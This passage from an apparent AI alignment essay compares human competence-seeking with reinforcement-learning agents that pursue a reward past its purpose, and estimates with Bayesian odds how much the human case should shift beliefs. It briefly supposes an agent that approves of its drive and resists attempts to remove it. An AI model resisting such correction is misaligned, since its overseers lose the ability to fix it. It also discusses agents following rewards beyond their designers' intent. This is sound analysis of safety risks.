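It is hard to say whether an artificial agent would also approve of its own competence-seeking. It might have no opinion about its drives, or its developers might have trained it to give up any activity that interfered with its work. If it did approve, it might resist attempts to remove the drive, and the human case would then understate the problem. The two cases also differ in what counts as a failure. A person who plays cards does nothing wrong, because people owe nothing to natural selection, but the people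 who build a robot to stack boxes have good reason to object if it does something else.

### How much the comparison should change an estimate

Bayes's rule gives a rough way to weigh the human case. The odds of a conclusion after seeing some evidence are

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the conclusion is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false).

For the strong conclusion, that a trained agent keeps pursuing competence after the reward stops, the likelihood ratio should be close to 1. People's competence drive stays on for life, so we would expect them to pursue useless skills whether or not the conclusion is true. A ratio of 1.1 seems generous, and it would raise a 10% estimate for a particular agent to about 11%. The 1.1 is a judgement, but even a ratio of 2 would raise the estimate only to about 18%.

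The human case supports the weak conclusion better. For someone who knew nothing about reinforcement learning, it might justify a likelihood ratio of 3, which would raise an estimate of 50% to 75%. But we already know why a learner follows a reward past its purpose, and we have seen agents do it in experiments. The human case works through the same mechanism, so it shouldn't count in full as new evidence. For someone who already puts the chance at 80%, a ratio of about 1.3 seems reasonable and would raise it to 84%.

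The human case is more useful for suggesting what the problem might look like in very capable agents. The agents in most of the experiments operated in simple environments and couldn't have understood their designers' purposes. People can understand and explain a drive's purpose and still ignore it, so designers shouldn't rely on an agent's intelligence to make it care about the purpose of a competence reward. People also pursue mastery in activities that nobody could have predicted from the drive's origins, such as long FreeCell streaks and record-breaking window cleaning. Testing an agent on a list of foreseeable distractions may therefore miss the one it eventually finds.
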